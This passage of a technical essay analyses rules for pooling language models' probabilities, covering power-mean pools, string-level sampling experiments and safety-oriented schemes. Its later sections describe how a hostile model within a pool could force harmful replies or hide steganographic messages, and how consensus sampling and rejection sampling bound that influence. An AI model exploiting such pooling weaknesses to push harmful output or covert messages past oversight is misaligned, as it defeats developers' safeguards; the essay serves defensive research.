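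Pennock and Wellman prove a general version of this for networks of events, where each event has a table of probabilities given the events it depends on. No rule that preserves unanimity can pool each table separately and still depend only on the agents' overall distributions, unless it copies one agent. In their example, two agents assign probabilities to two related events. Averaging their probabilities for the first event, and then for the second given the first, gives a probability of 0.30 that both occur. Starting with the second event instead gives 0.333 from the same opinions.

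### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues demonstrated the difference with GPT-2 and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities under the two prompts should favour people who fit both descriptions. They generated 200 completions with a search that ranked partial texts by the token-level product, then scored each completion in two ways. For the token-level score, they multiplied the two next-token distributions and renormalised at every step. For the string-level score, they multiplied the finished completion's probabilities under the two prompts and normalised once, across all 200 completions.

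Both scores were low for "James Baldwin", a likely author but an unlikely physicist. Compared with the string-level score, the token-level score gave too much probability to vaguer completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words such as "a" and "my" are likely first words under both prompts, so the token-level product gives them high probability before taking account of what follows.

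As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that expressed the combination directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the string-level scores but only 0.090 for the token-level scores, which is not significantly different from zero.

The gap is large, but the experiment used one small, old model and a single pair of prompts. The search also selected completions with high token-level scores, which may have narrowed the range of those scores and so weakened their correlation with anything else. The examples still support the explanation because, according to the formula, token-level pooling should overrate completions like "a great guy".

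Exact string-level pooling is impractical, so Chan and colleagues approximate it by developing several partial texts in parallel and shifting computation towards the more promising ones. In their benchmarks, closer approximations of the product were mostly associated with higher accuracy. Their method takes more computation than ordinary decoding. A precaution that needs less would be to record the overlap for several tokens after each candidate opening and avoid openings after which it drops sharply.

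### When independence survives

Grouping also explains an apparent contradiction between two claims about independence, which concern different sets of outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew write that no multiplicative rule, a class that includes the logarithmic pool, preserves independence unless it copies one component. Pennock and Wellman write that the logarithmic pool always maintains independence between two events when they are the only events.

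With only two events, there are four possible outcomes, one for each combination of happening and not happening. If every component treats the events as independent, each of its four probabilities is a product aᵢ(x)·bᵢ(y), where x records whether the first event happens and y whether the second does. The logarithmic pool is then proportional to

[ a₁(x)^w₁ · … · aₙ(x)^wₙ ] · [ b₁(y)^w₁ · … · bₙ(y)^wₙ ]

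which is again a function of x times a function of y, so the events stay independent. The same argument works for any number of variables, provided that every component factorises in this way and that the variables together specify the outcome completely.

Pooling can break independence that both models share, even if only one combination contains two outcomes. Suppose two models both treat refusing and writing formally as independent, with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations. A formal refusal can begin with "Unfortunately" or "Regrettably". One model gives these probabilities of 0.24 and 0.01, and the other reverses them. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives formal refusals a probability of 0.12 and each of the other combinations 0.29. Refusing and writing formally then each have a probability of 0.41, so independence would require formal refusals to have a probability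 of 0.17.

This example has five outcomes, the smallest number to which Genest and Wagner's impossibility theorem applies. Elkin and Pettigrew's statement is therefore too strong for four outcomes but correct for five or more.

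## From minimum to maximum: the power mean pools

The linear and logarithmic pools both belong to the power mean pools, a family of rules ranging from the minimum of the components' probabilities to the maximum. In a 2026 study of language models, the minimum rule gave the most accurate answers overall. A mathematical analysis from the same year found that this rule can predict data worse than its components do on average. Both results can be true because accuracy and predictive fit are different measures of performance.

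### One parameter for all the averages

A power mean pool raises each component's probability to the power r, takes the weighted average, undoes the power and renormalises:

P(x) = ( w₁·p₁(x)^r + … + wₙ·pₙ(x)^r )^(1/r) / Z_r

Z_r is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes. Koliander and colleagues call this rule Hölder pooling. Setting r to 1 gives the linear pool. Letting r approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool, and Z_r becomes the overlap Z. At r = −1 the rule uses the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. As r falls towards −∞, only the smallest probability for each outcome counts, and as r rises towards +∞, only the largest does. Positive weights have no effect at these two extremes.

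In the toy case, the minimum rule takes 0.02 for "Sure", 0.02 for "Sorry" and 0.28 for "Generally". Dividing by their sum, 0.32, gives pooled probabilities of about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88. The table compares the minimum rule with other power mean pools at equal weights. Its last column shows the results for the rare harmful token from earlier, which two models each give a probability of 0.1% while disagreeing about everything else.

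| r | Rule | "Sure" and "Sorry" (each) | "Generally" | Rare harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.06 | 0.88 | 83% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.11 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 0 | Geometric (logarithmic pool) | 0.23 | 0.54 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | Between the two pools | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.2% |
| 1 | Arithmetic (linear pool) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.1% |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.05% |

"Generally" ranks first for every r below about 0.655. The same arithmetic explains the last two columns. If all components give a token the same probability p, the pool gives it p/Z_r. A power mean never falls as r rises, and Z_r is one at r = 1, so Z_r is at most one for smaller r and at least one for larger r. Shared probabilities therefore grow below r = 1 and shrink above it. The logarithmic pool's tendency to promote a token that no model favours gets much worse as the pool approaches the minimum.

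### Veto or coverage

If r is zero or less, any component can rule out an outcome by giving it probability zero. If r is above zero, the pool gives an outcome some probability whenever any component with positive weight does. Koliander and colleagues suggest a larger r for people who are averse to risk, because the pool then keeps more outcomes possible. This suits a forecaster who must not overlook a disaster, but the advice should be reversed for a decoder, because it will sometimes write the outputs that remain possible.

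The value of r also affects soft vetoes. Suppose two models each give a token a probability of 0.20, and the model with a weight of 0.1 then cuts the token's odds a millionfold. The pooled odds fall only about fourfold in the logarithmic pool, but about 80,000-fold in the harmonic pool and 800,000-fold under the minimum rule. Under the harmonic or minimum rule, a model with a small weight could therefore veto a token, but this would let a helpful model block a refusal as easily as it would let a safety model block other tokens.

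Between 0 and 1 the suppression has a limit. If we drop every term but one from the numerator and use the fact that Z_r is at most one, we get

P(x) ≥ wᵢ^(1/r) · pᵢ(x)

With r = 0.5 and equal weights, the pool of two models gives a token at least a quarter of the probability that either model gives it. Model B (harmless) therefore cannot lower "Sure" below 0.175 as long as Model A (helpful) gives it 0.70. Amplification is also limited, because Z_r cannot fall below w₁^(1/r) + … + wₙ^(1/r), its value when the components share no outcomes. For two equally weighted models and r = 0.5, this minimum is one half, so if both models give a token the same probability, the pool can at most double it.

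Both limits disappear as r approaches zero. The family therefore contains no rule with an unlimited veto and limited amplification. A developer who wants one model to suppress a token almost completely must either accept that tokens no model favours can become common or add a safeguard outside the pool.

All power mean pools preserve unanimity, and if every component ranks one token above another, so does the pool. But external Bayesianity holds only at r = 0. With the harm scores from the earlier example, for instance, the minimum rule gives "Sorry" 0.16 if the program applies the scores to each model before pooling and 0.07 if it applies them afterwards. Marginalisation holds only at r = 1, so a compromise such as r = 0.5 has neither property.

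Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, divides the outcomes into regions, geometrically pools the components that cover each region, and combines the regions linearly. This avoids choosing a single r. Applied to truncated token lists, the method would geometrically pool the tokens that appear on both models' lists, while a token on only one list would keep some probability. The pool could then never be empty, but it would lose the absolute veto, which is the reason for truncating the safety model's list.

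### Each rule as a nearest compromise

The linear and logarithmic pools minimise the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A similar result covers the rest of the family, using the α-divergence:

D_α(q‖p) = [ 1 − Σ q(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α) ] / ( α·(1−α) )

The α-divergence between q and p is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(q‖p), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(p‖q). At α = 0.5, swapping q and p does not change its value.

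The distribution q with the smallest weighted sum of D_α(q‖pᵢ) is the power mean pool with r = 1 − α. Nielsen (2008), in *α-centroids and α-barycenters of probability measures*, credits this theorem to Shun-ichi Amari, who published it in 2007. *q-Paths* (2021) repeats the derivation for distributions that do not sum to one, and Chan and colleagues use calculus to prove the theorem for language models.

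A shorter proof follows the one for the logarithmic pool. By the definition of the pool P, the weighted sum of the pᵢ(x)^r equals (Z_r·P(x))^r. Substituting this into the sum of divergences gives

Σᵢ wᵢ·D_α(q‖pᵢ) = Z_r^r · D_α(q‖P) + (1 − Z_r^r) / ( r·(1−r) )

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q equals P. As r approaches zero, the last term becomes −log Z, the minimum value found earlier for the logarithmic pool. The minimum and maximum pools are limits of these solutions.

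This turns the choice of r into a choice of divergence, which helps only if there is another basis for choosing the divergence. The way developers tuned the models may provide one. Shi and colleagues show that the usual penalty, the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, leads to the logarithmic pool. If the developers had instead penalised the divergence from the reference to the tuned model, the matching decoding rule would be the harmonic pool. A penalty based on an α-divergence leads to a power mean with a negative exponent. Except for the usual penalty, these rules are approximations even for whole replies, because they leave out an extra constant in the exact solution.

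The rule for scoring predictions can also determine which pool to use. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* assigns a pooling rule to each scoring rule, pairing the logarithmic pool with the logarithmic score and the linear pool with the quadratic score, which is based on squared errors. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves, under a technical condition, that the matching pool guarantees the largest possible gain over the components' weighted average score. This gain is the same whichever outcome occurs. The linear pool therefore has the same guarantee for squared error that the logarithmic pool has for log loss.

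### The likelihood guarantee

A weaker guarantee for log loss covers a whole range of rules. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that, for r between 0 and 1,

log P(x) ≥ w₁·log p₁(x) + … + wₙ·log pₙ(x)

for every outcome x to which all components give positive probability. They state it for equal weights, but the proof works for any non-negative weights that sum to one.

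The right side is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean. When r ≥ 0, the power mean is at least as large as the geometric mean. When r ≤ 1, Z_r is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. Both facts hold when r is between 0 and 1, which proves the inequality. The pool's log-likelihood is therefore at least the weighted average of the components' log-likelihoods on every data point.

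Outside this range one of the two steps can fail. For the minimum rule, Razafindralambo and colleagues take two classifiers that give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The minima for the correct and wrong labels are 0.01 and 0.1, so after normalizing, the pool gives the correct label 0.091. The pool's log-likelihood is −2.40, slightly below the two classifiers' average of −2.36. For the maximum rule, suppose two classifiers each give the correct label 0.9, but one gives the two wrong labels 0.03 and 0.07 and the other gives them 0.07 and 0.03. The maxima sum to 1.04, so normalizing lowers the correct label's probability to 0.865.

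Both failures are clearer in the toy case. If the actual outcome is "Sure", on which the models disagree, the minimum rule has a log loss of 2.77, compared with an average of 2.13 for the two models. If it is "Generally", on which they agree, the maximum rule has a log loss of 1.79, compared with 1.27 for each model. Razafindralambo and colleagues replace the classifiers with two bell curves and show that every r below 0 can fail where the components disagree strongly, and every r above 1 can fail where they agree.

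These are failures at particular points, so a rule outside the range can still do well on average. The researchers tested this on deep ensembles, sets of neural networks that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They trained five ensembles of ten networks for each of three tasks and measured the log loss on test data for many values of r.

| Task | Data | Best r |
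|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions in seven classes, about two thirds of them benign moles | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | Positive and negative film reviews | 0.6 to 1 |

Every pool with r between 0 and 1 outperformed the individual networks on all three tasks. The minimum rule did worse than the individual networks, especially on CIFAR-100, where a hundred classes leave more room for conflicting predictions. The maximum rule did better than the minimum rule but did not clearly outperform a single network on DermaMNIST. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool was consistently better than the other.

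In a further test on CIFAR-100, the researchers copied one trained network and added small random changes to each copy's logits, except the one for the correct class. The copies nearly agreed on the correct answer and differed elsewhere, and the maximum rule performed worst, as the theory predicts.

The ensembles are a poor guide to choosing r for models with different objectives. Their networks all learned the same task from the same data, so if one gives the correct class a tiny probability, it is usually a chance error that the others should be able to override. Model B, however, is meant to give "Sure" a low probability.

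### Sampling from a pool of whole replies

Chan and colleagues compared pools from the same family on text generation. They pooled the probabilities of whole strings and approximated the resulting distribution with sequential Monte Carlo.

The program starts with several empty texts, called particles. It extends each one by drawing a next token from a pooled distribution, as an ordinary token-level decoder would. It then multiplies the particle's weight by a correction for the difference between this distribution and the string-level pool. For the logarithmic pool, the correction is the overlap Zₜ at that step. A text therefore loses weight where the models strongly disagree, and by the end this loss exactly cancels the advantage that token-level pooling gave it.

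When a few particles hold too much of the total weight, the program redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones. As the number of particles grows, the weighted texts converge on the string-level pool.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). Each pool had two equally weighted components, either one model with two different prompts or two models with the same prompt. The researchers used ten particles and repeated each run with five random seeds, on 100 examples from each of five tasks:

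- sorting words alphabetically (from BIG-Bench Hard)
- turning questions into database queries (Spider)
- writing JSON data that fits a given schema
- solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K)
- answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU)

They scored expected accuracy, the share of the total weight that falls on correct outputs. The table shows their results for two prompts as percentages, averaged over the three models.

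| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Linear pool | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 25.6 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Database queries | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| JSON | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics | 57.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Multiple choice | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

The "product" here has weights that sum to one, so it is the logarithmic pool. The minimum beat the linear pool in all 15 combinations of task and model, while the product beat it in 14 and tied in one. The minimum beat the product in 11 of the 15, though often by less than a percentage point.

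The comparison with the better single prompt is less one-sided, with the minimum winning in nine of the 15 combinations. Chan and colleagues name MMLU as the exception, and no pool beat the better prompt on that benchmark with any model. But the minimum also scored lower than the better prompt for Qwen on mathematics (79.1% against 84.8%) and, by less than a percentage point, for Phi on database queries and Qwen on JSON.

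The averages for mathematics depend heavily on Phi. Its two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, remarkably low for the largest of the three models, while the product scored 33.1%. The low scores probably reflect the prompts more than Phi's ability at arithmetic, so this gain may be weak evidence about pooling in general.

Chan and colleagues think pooling helps most on examples where both prompts do moderately well, and their plots of individual examples support this. If both prompts give the correct answer a fair probability but make different mistakes, a consensus rule removes most of the mistakes. Pooling a prompt that succeeds with one that fails mainly makes the result worse.

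Pairs of different models showed similar gains over the better component but took much longer to run. On the JSON task, an ordinary run of one model took about 0.3 seconds per example, and token-level pooling took about 2 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles took nearly 5 seconds when the components shared a vocabulary, and between 76 and 155 seconds when it had to run byte by byte.

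Most of the benefit seems to come from the weights. Switching off the redrawing step barely changed accuracy, and using more than ten particles made little difference either. Using more than two prompts with the minimum rule improved Llama and Phi but made Qwen worse on word sorting and database queries.

### Why a mixture cannot beat its best component

The linear pool's weak results have a simple explanation. Let C be the set of correct replies. By the marginalisation property, a string-level linear pool produces one of them with probability

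P(C) = Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ(C)

The pool's expected accuracy is therefore the weighted average of its components' accuracies, and it cannot exceed that of the best one.

This gives a check on the sampling method, because the linear pool's true accuracy is known in advance. Chan and colleagues report that the measured accuracy approaches the average as they add particles. With ten particles it was usually close to the average, but not always. Phi scored 3.9% on mathematics when the average of the two prompts was about 10%, and Llama scored 39.3% on database queries when the average was about 37%. Differences of a point or two between rules are therefore unreliable.

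The same holds for harmful replies, so the risk of a string-level linear pool always lies between the risks of its safest and riskiest components. For any r below 1, a power mean pool can be riskier than its riskiest component, because it can amplify a risk that all components share.

The result does not extend to averaging token by token. Suppose one model always begins with "Sure" and continues safely. The other almost always refuses, but if a reply has already begun with "Sure", it goes on to give dangerous instructions. Alone, each model almost never gives a harmful reply. Averaging their next-token probabilities equally produces replies that begin with "Sure" about half the time. About half of those go on to give the dangerous instructions, so about a quarter of all replies are harmful.

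For the same reason, the average is not a strict upper limit for methods that average tokens, although Chan and colleagues draw it as one. The two such methods they tested, UniTE and GaC, did score below it.

The limit also assumes that the program samples its reply. If two models each assign 40% probability to the correct answer and spread the rest over different wrong answers, none above 30%, a sample from their linear pool is correct 40% of the time, while the pool's most probable answer is correct every time.

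### Accuracy and likelihood

The two studies use different scores, which can rank the pooling rules differently. Expected accuracy averages the probability that the pool gives to the correct answer, while log-likelihood averages the logarithm of that probability.

We can treat the three tokens of the toy case as possible answers to two questions, where the models give the same probabilities for both questions. The correct answer is "Generally" for the first question and "Sure" for the second.

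| Rule | First question | Second question | Expected accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| Linear pool | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

The minimum rule has the highest accuracy and the worst log loss. It gains much more probability on the first question, where the models agree, and that gain counts in full toward accuracy. On the second question it nearly rules out the correct answer, which lowers accuracy a little but likelihood a lot. If one model gave a correct answer a probability of one in a million, the minimum rule could lose about 14 nats on that question alone, whereas accuracy could fall by at most one question's worth.

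Likelihood is the better score when someone will use the probabilities themselves, as in a weather forecast or a medical diagnosis. A decoder only draws replies from its distribution, so how often those replies are good or bad matters more. That frequency is a sum of probabilities, like accuracy. This favours Chan and colleagues' measure of success, but not necessarily the minimum rule.

Their tasks all have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, and an answer is more likely to be right when two prompts agree on it. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not measure how much the minimum rule promotes a harmful token to which both models give low probability.

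## Which properties suit safety-relevant objectives

The pooling axioms come from work on combining beliefs, where a component's probability estimates the chance that something is true. A tuned language model's probabilities also reflect what its developers rewarded, so an axiom that suits a panel of forecasters may not suit a decoder. The choice of axioms also depends on whether the objectives can be traded off. A developer can balance brevity against detail, but a safety limit should hold however helpful a dangerous answer would be. If several models are all meant to be safe, the pooling rule should still work when one of them turns out to be adversarial.

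### Beliefs and objectives

Elkin and Pettigrew restrict their survey to credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions. A pretrained model's probabilities fit this description fairly well, because the probability of a token is a forecast of how a text continues. Perfect tuning adds the reward, divided by the penalty λ, to the reference model's log-probability. Data can show that the reference model's forecast is wrong but cannot refute the reward, because the reward is an objective.

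*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* goes further and treats the whole distribution as a goal. It draws on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they aim to bring about, and uses log-probability as utility. Taking a weighted sum of these utilities, as welfare economists commonly do with people's utilities, and applying softmax gives the logarithmic pool. This argument for the pool doesn't rely on truth or evidence, but it assumes that the utilities share a scale and that a large enough gain for one goal can make up for any loss to another.

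External Bayesianity remains a practical requirement when the models represent objectives instead of beliefs, because a shared filter should have the same effect whether it is applied before or after pooling. The argument for it from ideal Bayesian updating no longer applies, because a reward isn't a report of private evidence. Unanimity preservation still makes sense, because identical models have no disagreement to resolve. Marginalisation does too, because a choice between synonyms should not change how often a system refuses.

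The other properties need new arguments. If a forecaster knows that an outcome is impossible, the group should also assign it zero probability. A tuned model's near-zero probability may reflect a prohibition, a stylistic preference or an accident of training, and only a prohibition might justify constraining the other models. Forecasters are treated equally on the assumption that they are equally reliable, but reliability doesn't determine whether two objectives matter equally. The logarithmic pool's amplification of small shared risks is also unjustified for objectives, because only experts' evidence could justify it.

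These are the verdicts for three cases:

| Property | Two goals traded off | A safety limit | One model may be hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| External Bayesianity | useful | useful, mainly for bans | unimportant |
| Identical distributions stay the same | wanted | wanted | wanted |
| Shared rankings are kept | wanted | wanted among permitted replies | wanted if enough models share them |
| Shared small risks stay small | helpful | essential | essential |
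| Veto | weak or none | for the safety model only | for several models together |
| Marginalisation | wanted | wanted | wanted |
| Equal treatment | a fair default | wrong | right |

### Two goals traded off

Suppose one model gives more probability to short replies and another to long ones. If a medium length replaces "Generally" in the toy case, the equal-weight linear pool produces a short or long reply 72% of the time. The logarithmic pool produces a medium one 54% of the time, which is probably what someone who asked for a balance wanted. Alternating between short and long replies serves both goals across many replies, but a user reading a single reply usually gets one extreme.

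Hamidieh and colleagues also tested their formula on a trade-off of this kind, using models that call software tools. They tuned one model for correct calls and another for short reasoning, and compared these, alone and combined, with a model trained directly for both. Alone, each tuned model matched the directly trained model on at most one of the two behaviours, while the combination came close on both. As the weight on brevity rose, the combined and directly trained models both reasoned much more briefly, with similar accuracy.

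A developer can estimate the weights from a small set of replies scored with the target reward. Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights on the existing models that best predict those scores, then measure how well the prediction works on replies left out of the fit. They held out each of 50 tuned models in turn and predicted it from the others. A prediction counted as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the held-out model than the reference was. Of the 23 predictions with a good fit, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. Where the fit was poor, scaling up the weights did not close the gap. A developer therefore cannot reach a new objective by adjusting weights if none of the existing models represents it.

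For ordinary goals, the logarithmic pool's veto is mostly a nuisance. A model trained for brevity might give a long program a tiny probability even when nothing shorter answers the question. Setting a minimum for each model's probabilities would limit this effect. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point if the developer checks how they affect actual replies, because the models may differ in sharpness.

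### A safety limit that should not be traded

When two models are tuned from the same reference, an equal-weight logarithmic pool adds half of each reward, divided by λ, to the reference's log-probability. Suppose the reference gives a dangerous reply and a safe one equal probability, but the dangerous reply's harmlessness reward is 10λ lower and its helpfulness reward is 12λ higher. The pool then makes the dangerous reply e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the safe one. A higher weight on harmlessness raises the helpfulness reward needed to outweigh a given penalty, but no finite penalty is a strict limit because a large enough helpfulness reward can still outweigh it.

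A limit calls for a one-sided veto, in which the safety model can rule out a reply but the helpful model cannot rule out a refusal. No symmetric rule for two models can provide this. A rule is symmetric if swapping the models never changes the result, so if a zero from one model always makes the pooled probability zero, a zero from the other must do the same. Unequal weights make a logarithmic pool asymmetric, but every model with a positive weight still has a veto.

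The simplest alternative is a hard constraint on the pool. The program generates a reply, a classifier checks it, and the program draws again if the classifier rejects it. If the classifier misses a share m of unsafe replies and never rejects a safe one, the remaining risk is

m·P(U) / (1 − (1 − m)·P(U))

where P(U) is the pool's risk before the check. With 10% of unsafe replies missed, a pooled risk of 4.8% falls to 0.5%, but a pooled risk of 50% falls only to 9%. The constraint therefore works best on a pool that is already fairly safe. It also requires the classifier to recognise unsafe replies, which may be difficult for something like a deliberately planted flaw in a long program.

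The other approach uses the safety model's own probabilities. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, describe a sampler that can be adapted for this. It draws a complete reply y from one model, a, and accepts it with probability

min(1, K·b(y)/a(y))

where b is a safer model and K a chosen tolerance. Their version draws again after a rejection, so model a keeps a veto over anything it never writes. If the program instead takes a single reply from b after a rejection, the output has the distribution

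P(y) = min(a(y), K·b(y)) + (1 − ν)·b(y)

where ν is the chance that the program accepts the first draw. Both terms are multiples of b(y) or smaller, so the risk is at most K + 1 times the safety model's risk, and anything the safety model rules out stays ruled out. Model a cannot rule out a refusal in the same way, because b writes the reply after every rejection.

In the toy case, with Model A (helpful) as a, Model B (harmless) as b and K = 1, this rule gives "Sure" a probability of 0.03, "Sorry" 0.50 and "Generally" 0.47. If further tuning cuts Model A's odds of "Sorry" a thousandfold, the rule still gives "Sorry" 0.49, whereas the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives it 0.01. However, any needless refusals by Model B carry over whenever the program falls back on it. The rule also fails external Bayesianity, so a developer who adds a filter should apply it to the final reply.

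Even a crude constraint can work about as well as mixing. Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam, which gives only the safe model a veto, with a baseline that fixes the opening of the reply in advance. With the fixed opening, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 82.0% of standard HarmBench requests, compared with 94.4% and 79.6% with AlignBeam. It also refused slightly more harmless questions, 23.7% against 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard. Adding a safety prompt did not help, as the average refusal rate on harmful requests was 14.3% with the prompt and 16.9% without it.

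### When one of the models may be hostile

Equal treatment is the right policy when a developer has several models meant to be safe and doesn't know which might be faulty. Even with equal weights, though, the usual pools give a hostile model too much influence. In a logarithmic pool, one hostile model can rule out every safe reply by assigning it zero probability. A linear pool of three models sends the user a hostile model's reply a third of the time.

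Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from the fact that a median resists outliers better than an average. Their median rule gives each reply the median of its probabilities under the models, then renormalises. Let S be a set of safe models that form a majority. For any reply, the median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in S, and the highest is at most the sum of all the probabilities in S. Before renormalising, the median rule's risk is therefore at most the sum of the safe models' risks. The total before renormalising is at least

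Δ(S) = Σ min pᵢ(y)

where the minimum is over models in S and the sum is over replies. Dividing gives

P(U) ≤ Σ pᵢ(U) / Δ(S)

with the sum over the models in S. However large the hostile minority's probabilities are, they don't appear in the bound. But no efficient way of sampling from this distribution is known, and the bound is useful only if the safe models overlap.

The idea of sampling where models agree comes from Vyas and colleagues, who wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. They split the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, train a model on each half, and combine the models with the minimum rule or an equal-weight logarithmic pool. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model would output the other's memorised text, so both rules remove both texts and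 keep everything else.

Under the minimum rule, every pooled probability is at most either model's probability divided by the sum of the minima. The chance of copying a work is therefore at most the chance that the model trained without it would generate it by accident, divided by that sum. Vyas and colleagues also tested rejection sampling on an image model whose training data included many copies of two extra pictures. The sampler rejected only 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy of either picture.

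In the copyright setting, neither model is adversarial. Under the minimum rule, an adversarial model can force a harmful reply by giving every safe reply a probability of zero. If the other models give the harmful reply even a tiny probability, it is the only reply left, and renormalising raises its probability to 100%.

### Consensus sampling step by step

Consensus sampling needs only the ability to draw replies from each model and to compute any reply's probability under each. The developer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds R. In each round:

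1. The program picks one of the k models at random and draws a reply y from it. This is the same as drawing from their equal-weight linear pool.
2. It computes the probability of y under all k models and averages the s smallest.
3. It divides this by the average of all k probabilities and accepts y with that probability.

If the program has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. The following example has three models, one of them hostile, and s = 2.

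| Reply | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safe reply | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Second safe reply | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Harmful reply | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 33.4% | 0.3% |

The hostile model's certainty makes the harmful reply a frequent candidate but barely raises its chance of being accepted, because the two smallest probabilities for that reply both come from the safe models. With R = 5, the program returns the harmful reply 0.23% of the time and abstains 7.7% of the time. The linear pool would return the harmful reply 33.4% of the time, the median rule would return it 0.125% of the time, and the logarithmic pool would always return it.

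Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing y and then accepting it is

(average of all k) × (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k)

which is simply the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R times that average. Now add this up over all unsafe replies. For each reply, the s smallest probabilities sum to no more than the probabilities under any fixed set of s models, including the s models with the lowest total risk. The sum is therefore at most R times those models' average risk. In the example, this gives a limit of 0.5%.

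The proof works for every possible set of unsafe replies, so nobody has to define "unsafe" first. Kalai and colleagues were especially concerned with steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text or images, because inspecting the output provably cannot detect some forms of it. They show that a hostile minority can affect the result only by determining which of R safely drawn replies the program returns, or whether it abstains. That choice carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5. They also prove that no other method can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case risk guarantee.

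The number s also sets how many models it takes to block a reply, because the average of the s smallest probabilities is zero only if at least s models give the reply zero probability. With s = 1, a single model can block any reply, and a hostile one can force the program to abstain every time. With s = 2 and three models, it takes two models to block a reply. With s = k, the program accepts every draw and is a linear pool.

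The sampler satisfies unanimity preservation, because it always accepts the first draw when the models are identical. It fails external Bayesianity, but that matters little here. The provider of a hostile model might not apply a shared filter honestly, so the developer should filter the final reply and abstain if the filter rejects it, which can only lower the risk.

### Why abstaining helps

Renormalising makes a pool's probabilities sum to one even when its components hardly agree, which is how the rare harmful token rose from 0.1% under both models to 4.8% in the logarithmic pool.

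An abstaining version of the logarithmic pool would avoid most of this increase. The program could draw from the linear pool and accept each outcome with probability equal to its geometric average divided by its arithmetic average, a ratio that never exceeds one. In each round, the program would return the harmful token with probability 0.1%, the same as under either model, and reject its draw about 98% of the time. After five rounds, the total risk would be just under 0.5%. The method also works on complete replies, because it doesn't require computing the overlap over all possible replies.

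A user who reruns the program until it answers faces the original risk, because 4.8% of the replies it returns are still harmful. The same applies to consensus sampling, where retrying amounts to raising R. With s = 1 in the three-model example, five rounds would return the harmful reply only 0.5% of the time, but retrying without limit would always return it. A deployed system therefore needs a fixed response to an abstention, such as a standard refusal, and a limit on repeated requests.

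### Overlap and the length of replies

Low overlap does not weaken consensus sampling's risk guarantee, but it makes the program abstain more often. Let a be the number of models that may be hostile, k − s, and let Δ be the largest overlap, measured by the minimum rule, among any a + 1 of the safe models. If a majority are safe, Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of abstaining is at most

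(1 − Δ/s)^R

In the three-model example, Δ is 0.80 and the limit is 7.8%, just above the actual 7.7%. If the overlap Δ were only 0.2, the limit would be 0.9^R and would take 22 rounds to fall below 10%. By then the risk guarantee would have risen to 22 times the safe models' average.

The minimum rule's guarantee becomes much looser in long replies. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter language models on separate halves of a body of web text. Combining the models token by token slightly improved predictions, lowering the average log loss from 3.20 to 3.16 under the minimum rule and 3.13 under the logarithmic pool. But the minimum rule's guarantee loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, it would loosen by a factor of about seven million over 100 tokens.

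That may be acceptable for copyright, because a model that has never seen a passage becomes exponentially less likely to write it as the passage gets longer. But a safe model might give some dangerous answer one time in ten thousand, whatever its length, and multiplying that risk by seven million makes the guarantee useless. The same mathematical guarantee may therefore be unsuitable for safety even if it works for long copied passages.

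Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. Developers could use the method for short, tightly specified answers, where models are more likely to agree exactly, or have a small trusted model write every reply using hints from different large models. They mostly leave this to future work.

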